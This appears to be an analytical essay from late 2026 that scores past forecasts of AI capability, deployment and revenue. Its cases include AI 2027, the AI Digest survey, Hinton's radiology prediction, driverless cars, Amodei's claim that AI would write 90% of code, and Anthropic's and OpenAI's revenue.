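When forecasters grade their own predictions, the best safeguard is to publish enough for others to redo the grading. A public spreadsheet lists the authors' predictions and verdicts, so a critic can drop the categories they distrust and recompute the average. Outsiders can't recheck the November claim this way, because it depends on METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic removed.

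### Moving the dates out and back again

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have since moved their dates both later and earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the coding. Kokotajlo then moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). After METR's report, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, from about 2030 to 2027.

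Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, and if they can tell which way the next revision will go, they should make it now. It is therefore a better sign when revisions go both ways than when they always go the same way. Mowshowitz criticizes the November updates on similar grounds. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their development was speeding up, and he thinks many people waited for METR to confirm what they should already have believed. He reports that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But the companies had an interest in impressing investors, so waiting for an outside investigation wasn't unreasonable.

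### The AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would be a year later, which provides a test that doesn't depend on one group of authors. Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. Most participants came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they were far from typical. Half of them expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

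The survey had five questions about benchmarks, four about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models, one about revenue and one about public concern. The table leaves out the questions about risk levels. Its starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024. Some respondents didn't know about o3 when they answered.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
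|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
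| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for two, too low for two and too high for one. Their 80% intervals were about the right width, containing the result 81% of the time on average, although fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable interval. The forecasters could have avoided their worst miss, on Cybench. Some judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend, and many thought companies would prefer not to publish high hacking scores.

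The benchmark results are less certain than they look in the table. The RE-Bench figure covers only five of the seven tasks and a single model, so another company's model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after that change aren't strictly comparable.

Revenue was the big error, at 1.9 times the median forecast. Part of it was the survey's fault, because the starting value of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected growth of $16/4.7 = 3.4$ times, and actual growth from the correct starting point was $30.4/6.4 = 4.75$ times. The whole error therefore splits into two factors:

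$$\frac{30.4}{16} = \frac{6.4}{4.7} \times \frac{4.75}{3.4} \approx 1.36 \times 1.40.$$

The old baseline and the underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the shortfall. With the right baseline and the same expected growth, the forecast would have been about $22 billion, still well below the result. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the result, so many forecasters were also overconfident.

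The questions about risk levels asked for probabilities, which makes it possible to use the Brier score. The median forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. (OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion.) The average score is

$$\frac{0.4^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.7^2}{3} \approx 0.26,$$

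slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by saying 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and most of the damage came from the one about weapons.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later, and any difference could be due to chance. A good record over one year is therefore little help in deciding whose long-range forecast to believe. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for ordinary work.

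### Ajeya Cotra grades herself

Cotra came third in the survey. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had somewhat overestimated nearly every benchmark score and greatly underestimated revenue, which she had predicted would be $17 billion. The only benchmark she underestimated was FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24% a week after she answered. She had expected the opposite pattern, since the usual view is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

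At first she blamed a misreading. She had thought the question asked for total revenue for 2025, which did come to about $17 billion, but it asked for December's revenue multiplied by 12. Then she realised that she had just multiplied the starting value by a growth rate, so the misreading hadn't affected her answer. Forecasters should write down their reasoning, because without that record she could have credited herself with a correct forecast of the wrong quantity.

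Her predictions for the end of 2026 show how quickly resolution rules can become hard to apply. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, but METR has warned that its tasks can't give reliable figures above 16 hours, so nobody could tell if the forecast were exactly right. She was also about 80% confident that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal in maths or theoretical computer science. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September far exceeded that standard. She expected about one in five predictions at that confidence to fail, so one such miss is little reason to doubt her calibration.

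Her median revenue forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion by July. The median will therefore probably be too low again, but this time the range is wide enough.

### Longer forecasts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters" with excellent records at predicting world events. The questions covered AI and other subjects, such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, the institute could check 38 of the 172 questions, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all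 38.

The results for AI were different. Longterm Wiki, which summarises the institute's results, reports that superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that came true an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. It cites this as a sign that superforecasters systematically underestimate AI progress.

That may be so, but the two percentages can't establish it, because they include only events that happened. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 events, and ten of them happen. The average probability for those ten is 10%, which looks like a large underestimate. To show a bias, we would also need the forecasts for events that did not happen. The experts may have given those events higher probabilities too, which would mean they were more optimistic about AI in general, not necessarily better at predicting which events would happen.

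Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. Its predictions have since been scored several times. After a year, Nathan Delisle's audit found rough support for its central trend, a tenfold increase per year in "effective compute", with half of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) coming from more computing power and half from better algorithms. By mid-2026, investment in AI had exceeded the essay's forecasts, but its most important predictions, about automated research and its consequences, were still unresolved.

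A verdict on a forecast can quickly go out of date, as happened with revenue. In March 2026, Jamie Harris's evaluation put AI revenue at $60 billion a year at most, well below the roughly $100 billion that the essay had sketched. Four months later, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. Whether the forecast counts as correct depends on whether the essay meant that figure for the whole industry or for one company.

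The essay was most clearly wrong to expect that freely available models would fade as American companies kept their methods secret. The very best models are still proprietary, but by mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. The essay's case for locking down the laboratories depends on a larger gap, because secrecy that lasts a few months only delays a rival.

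### Steinhardt's forecast, four years early

Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* forecasts AI capabilities in 2030, so any score now is interim. Some of its claims can already be compared with what AI can do in 2026.

| Claim | Forecast for 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Superhuman | Has solved famous open problems |
| Serial speed | 42 tokens a second (middle half of outcomes: 4 to 170) | 45 to 80 on standard services |
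| Extra speed | 25 times faster for five times the cost | Up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price |
| Copies, counted at human speed | 1.5 million to 9 million, depending on how long training takes | About 26 million at OpenAI by autumn 2025 |

Steinhardt's forecast that AI would be superhuman at mathematics came true more than three years early on any ordinary reading. By October 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of other important open problems, and the best FrontierMath score had reached 94%. Steinhardt gave no rule for judging whether AI was "superhuman", so someone could insist that it must also be better than mathematicians at choosing which questions to ask, though few readers in 2023 would have required that.

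Serial speed is already slightly above Steinhardt's median forecast. His range was so wide that the result was likely to fall within it, and speed could still drop if companies move to larger models. His claim that an operator could pay for a further 25-fold increase looks much weaker, since no leading model is sold at the roughly 1,000 tokens a second he described.

Steinhardt's forecast of 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months would require 9 million copies working at human speed. If the work could take as long as the 1.2 years he allowed for training, 1.5 million copies would be enough. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in autumn 2025 was 19 trillion tokens a day. Steinhardt counted an hour of human thought as 30,000 tokens, or 720,000 in 24 hours, so that estimate is equivalent to 26 million copies at human speed. At that rate OpenAI would produce 1.8 million years of thought in 25 days.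 If an hour of human work takes 340,000 tokens instead, it would need about nine months.

His figures for copies at human speed were too low partly because he expected a far larger model, which would need 35 to 210 times as much arithmetic per token as Epoch AI guesses for GPT-5. His method also left out the large stocks of chips that companies built up for serving customers. He was right that there would be at least a million copies, but this happened in a different way than he expected. GPT-5 also can't do everything he expected of GPT2030, so a million copies of it are not equivalent to the million he forecast.

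### Do forecasters err in one direction?

Steinhardt thought that people tend to underestimate progress in a fast-moving field because they start from today's systems and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. The mathematical ability of Minerva, an earlier Google model, had surprised him and many competitive forecasters. He proposed measuring the past rate of progress and extending it.

Todd found the same bias towards underestimating AI progress in October 2026, when he scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of his panel. AI passed that score before the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median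 date of about 2054 for AI solving a major unsolved maths problem, which was 28 years too late. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

He attributes his errors to uncertainty about the pace of progress, which had sped up in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but it meant those forecasts would be too low if the fast trend continued and too high if it ended. He says he had corrected for this by the end of 2025, so correcting his newer forecasts again could overshoot.

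The AI Digest survey suggests that the bias is not universal. Its respondents predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. About eight months after they answered, Todd's panel predicted much lower scores for the end of 2026. The AI Digest respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. Early predictions of uplift in *AI 2027* were much too high. Whether forecasts are too high or too low seems to depend on the subject and on who was asked.

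The misses are also correlated. A single development, such as the success of reasoning models, can raise revenue and scores in maths, programming and computer use in the same year. Ten forecasts that were all too low may therefore reflect only one or two surprises. Progress also accelerated during Todd's 18-month period, so almost any group that expected steady growth would have forecast too little progress.

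Fame also distorts checks of past forecasts. Many people take *AI 2027* seriously because of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, says that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right and that OpenAI hired him a year later. Among the exceptions, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025 as he predicted; American limits on chip exports came in late 2022, not mid-2024; and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear.

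It was an impressive forecast, but people remember it because it came true. If 200 people write detailed predictions and each has a 2% chance of being mostly right by luck, about four will seem to have foreseen the future. The same applies to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who was one of the few to predict AI's success on unsolved maths problems. When progress is fast, the lucky forecasters will tend to be those who predicted the most progress. A reader who looks only at famous successes will then conclude that bold forecasts are usually right, though a slow decade would have made different forecasters famous.

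*AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo than the post that made him well known, because he already had a reputation when it appeared and people would have checked it whether or not it proved accurate. Progress at 65% to 90% of the predicted pace is a good result for such a detailed scenario, and better than most of the forecasts Todd scored. The fairest evidence on direction comes from groups whose members were fixed before anyone knew the outcomes, such as those in the AI Digest survey and the 2022 tournament, provided that the analysis includes the predictions that failed.

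## Checking past forecasts of deployment and use

Forecasts of how widely people will use AI need to be scored separately from forecasts of what it can do. A system passes through several stages between working in a laboratory and doing a job unsupervised, and those stages can be years apart.

| Stage | What it means | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | The system does the task as well as the people who now do it | A blind comparison on the same cases |
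| Released | People outside the developer can get it | A launch date, and a regulator's approval where the law requires one |
| Bought | Organisations pay for it | Revenue and contracts |
| Used often | It does, or helps with, a large share of the work | The share of scans, rides or lines of code |
| Trusted alone | Nobody checks each result | The share of work that goes out unreviewed |

Suppose a model could write acceptable client reports in January, its developer released it in March, and the consultancy bought it in June. By the following January, the analysts were using it for most reports, but the senior colleague still read every draft. Someone who had predicted that AI would "write consultants' reports" that year would be right about capability, release and purchase, a month early about frequent use, and wrong about trust. We can't tell from the prediction alone which of these the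 forecaster meant.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to The New Republic, he argued it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The forecast was due in 2021, or in 2026 at the latest.

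Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two eminent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. He also separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, a distinction that affects how the forecast is scored. The prediction is about capability, but the advice makes sense only if hospitals also trust AI to work alone, because a hospital that wants a doctor to check the machine's reading still needs radiologists. An American who entered medical school in 2016 would have finished specialist training in about 2025, so the advice was good only if hospitals had largely stopped hiring radiologists by then.

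AI has not made radiologists obsolete, despite a Nobel Prize winner's prediction. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025.

Those figures refute the advice but provide little evidence about the prediction. Hospitals might hire more radiologists even if software read every scan better, for example because a doctor has to sign each report or because quicker readings lead to more scans. Hinton named no test that would show whether he was right. His later version of the claim is much easier to defend than the one his audience heard. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said in May 2025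 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

He now expects a combination of AI and a radiologist to read most medical images. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo radiologist who already works partly this way. Her AI tool saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, but a doctor still interprets the scan. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knew people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like the original forecast.

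### Driverless cars

In September 2012, when California legalised tests of driverless cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that you could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could experience them. This was a forecast of when the cars would be released, and it implied a date no later than 2017. Google's project, which became the company Waymo, opened rides without a driver to the public in October 2020, about three years after that date and only around Phoenix.

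In his 2016 essay *The Third Transportation Revolution*, John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2021, human drivers still provided nearly all of the company's rides, and Lyft sold its self-driving division.

With driverless cars, the stages come in a different order. An office can use AI drafts for years while someone checks each one, but a taxi must be trusted to drive without a person at the wheel before it can carry its first paying passenger driverless. The company or the state can also limit that trust to certain roads or withdraw it. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway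 rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

Waymo continued to operate on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, the cars are much safer than people on average, but the average is a poor guide to how they handle rare situations such as a closed freeway. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents.

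Nine years after Brin's deadline, driverless taxis are capable, released, bought and heavily used in some places, and trusted to drive alone on some of the roads there. A forecast that "driverless cars will arrive" by some year could count as right or badly wrong on the same facts, depending on what "arrive" means.

### Ninety per cent of the code

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which meant between June and September 2025. He said that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He also said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure, so the forecast was about frequent use and not about trusting AI to work alone.

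He didn't say whose code he meant. The Information took him to mean all code everywhere, and on that reading the forecast has still not come true. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, lists figures from other companies in 2026, including 75% at Google, 60% at Airbnb and about 50% at Robinhood. The companies count different things, including new code, shipped code and any work that AI assisted.

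Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* applied the forecast only to Anthropic, a more generous reading, and still judged it false in October 2025. By then Amodei had told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then clarified that it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood estimated, partly from conversations with employees, that AI wrote about half of the lines of code that Anthropic merged. The share would be closer to 90% if it included all useful code, even single-use scripts.

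Anthropic has since published its own figures in a June 2026 report and in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* covers the report, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) covers the prospectus.

| Period | What counts as code | AI's share at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
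| Before February 2025 | Merged code | Low single digits |
| October 2025 | Merged code (Redwood's estimate) | About 50% |
| October 2025 | All useful code (Redwood's estimate) | Closer to 90% than 50% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Merged code | Over 80% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | All code, including scripts and experiments | Over 90% |
| September 2026 | "Contributions", which Anthropic doesn't define | Over 90% |

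If "contributions" means merged code, the share probably passed 90% between 15 and 18 months after Amodei spoke, so the forecast for Anthropic came true about a year late. Redwood's guess of 9 to 15 months was closer but also a little early.

A high share of AI-written code doesn't convert easily into a speed-up. Redwood guessed in 2025 that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. One reader replied that less than a fourfold gain would be surprising, because developers at a good company are responsible for the quality of what they merge. Kwa later estimated a speed-up of about 2.5 times for Anthropic's researchers, which is between the two.

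The newest figures are harder still to interpret. According to the prospectus, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, up from eight times in the second quarter. If people wrote 10% of that, each engineer would be writing

$$0.1 \times 45 = 4.5$$

times as much by hand as in 2024, which is implausible for people who now mostly direct and review Claude. For hand-written code merely to stay at its old level, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. Either "over 90%" is a large understatement or the two figures count different things. Anthropic also hasn't said how much of Claude's code reaches users without changes by a person, which is what we would need to know to judge whether Claude is trusted alone.

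### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes both forecasts. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the 2026 goal. It defines an intern as an AI that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

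That was on time, but OpenAI set the target, chose the definition and did the measuring. Altman gave no definition of "intern-level" that an outsider could have applied. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the target as an *autonomous* intern for tasks of a few days. The September definition covers tasks of the same length but has the intern working under human direction. People often had to step in even on tasks of four to eight hours, so a claim that the intern was autonomous would be harder to support.

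The evidence for frequent use is better. OpenAI counts agent-workdays, and its staff also ask one another for help less often. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. Posts in a main internal channel for technical support also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. These signs are informal, but they are based on what people did when they needed help, not on estimates of their own productivity.

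High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. According to eWeek, OpenAI has automated more of the execution than of the research agenda. Under the September definition, the forecast came true for capability and frequent use. OpenAI's 2028 target is an AI that it would trust to do research alone.

### Revenue ran ahead of the companies' own plans

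The forecasts about radiologists, cars and code all gave too early a date for the stage that mattered to most listeners. Forecasts of revenue, which measures the "bought" stage, have mostly been too low. Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated revenue for 2025, and Anthropic itself underestimated it for 2026.

In October 2025, Reuters' *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025) reported that the company's internal targets for the end of 2026 were annualized revenue of $20 billion in the base case and $26 billion in the best case. The table compares actual annualized revenue with the base case, using figures from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), Willison (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

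| Date | Anthropic's yearly rate | Multiple of the base target for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 0.45 |
| Early March 2026 | $19 billion | 0.95 |
| Early April 2026 | $30 billion | 1.5 |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 2.4 |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 3.3 |

A yearly rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so one good month can inflate it. But Anthropic's quarterly results support the same conclusion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion, nearly twice the "as much as $18 billion" that Anthropic had forecast for all of 2026. Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* reported that forecast, which Anthropic had just raised.

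Anthropic mistakenly expected its revenue growth to slow sharply. Todd calculates that revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but the company's base case assumed growth of 2.2 times. Extending the trend would have given a forecast of $90 billion for the end of 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that investors now expect about $74 billion, after growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. If investors are right, the trend forecast would have been about a fifth too high, and the company's base case too low by a factor of almost four.

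OpenAI's results show that not every trend can be extended. Its revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, which would have taken its annualized revenue from $20 billion to between $60 billion and $80 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that the figure was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2.

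If Anthropic reaches $74 billion and OpenAI stays at $50 billion, their combined annualised revenue will have grown 4.3-fold in a year, from $29 billion to $124 billion. Todd found that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. These combined figures are approximate because the companies define their yearly rates differently. The spring surge therefore looks like Anthropic catching up, and 2026 as a whole looks like a continuation of 2025. Revenue exceeded the forecasts largely because it kept growing at a rate that forecasters had thought unsustainable.

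Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so its revenue is closer to a measure of use than that of a company that mostly sells subscriptions. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But a company can spend heavily on tokens and still check all the output. Spending is also concentrated in a small share of organisations, with about 1,900 customers each having spent at least $1 million in the previous 12 months.

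### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. In the first rounds, held in 2025, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030 and to provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. Both forecasts are about frequent use and could come true without anyone trusting AI to work alone. They can't be scored yet.

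In spring 2026 the institute repeated one of its 2025 questions for the first time. It asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which runs up to 10. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (of the century), agriculture at 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. A technology can't reach level 8 unless it is used outside the laboratory, so the answers partly reflect expectations about adoption.

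Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level for people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did and closed half of the gap between the two groups. Still, the revisions were small. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

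The panel also expects artificial general intelligence much later than the AI companies do. The institute asked when most panellists would agree that it exists. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available AI that outperforms top professionals at 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The experts' median answer was 2050. But the survey closed on May 11, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's study of Anthropic, so some panellists would probably answer differently now.

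### Does organisational change set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace at which people and organisations change will limit how fast society is transformed more than progress in the models will. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal". According to *AGI is not a milestone*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, a useful system needs other inventions around it before an industry can benefit, and people adopt those inventions at human speed. Narayanan puts the timescale at decades in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (Persuasion).

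Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Suppose finding a drug takes three years and testing it takes seven. An AI that finds one in a month cuts the total from ten years to just over seven, which is 1.4 times as fast, and an even faster AI could save at most one more month. Kapoor and colleagues want to know which trials could safely go faster, for instance by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

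The usual reply is that AI used inside AI companies avoids most of these delays. A laboratory can use a model before releasing it, without waiting for a regulator or a purchasing department. Its staff know the tools, and much of their work is code that a computer can test. For forecasting how fast AI research will go, this internal use is what matters, even if hospitals adopt AI slowly.

Radiology supports Kapoor and colleagues, but it isn't a clean test because nobody established when, or whether, AI became better at the whole job. They also point to public resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. The freeway ban fits that explanation less well because California acted after cars had driven into a closure. Part of the remaining delay therefore comes from what the cars can't yet do.

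Anthropic's code supports the reply. Claude's share of merged code went from almost nothing to over 80% in little more than a year, and no hospital or transport authority has changed its methods that fast. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). At OpenAI, researchers' use of agents grew faster than other teams', so the kind of work seems to matter as well as the kind of organisation.

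The revenue figures are evidence against the strongest version of the organisational argument, since thousands of outside companies changed what they buy within months. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that buying tokens is easy, but reorganising a business around them takes much longer. The revenue figures don't show which view is right.

AI companies also face organisational delays. In August 2026, OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so researchers mostly switched to other work instead of stopping, an option that a hospital waiting for approval doesn't have.

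The remaining disagreement is about capability. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and in their first trials expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. If AI research depends mainly on open-ended judgement, quick adoption inside the laboratories will speed up coding and experiments much more than research as a whole. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over experts in TasteVal is evidence against Kapoor and colleagues' view, but only for problems with quick, checkable results.
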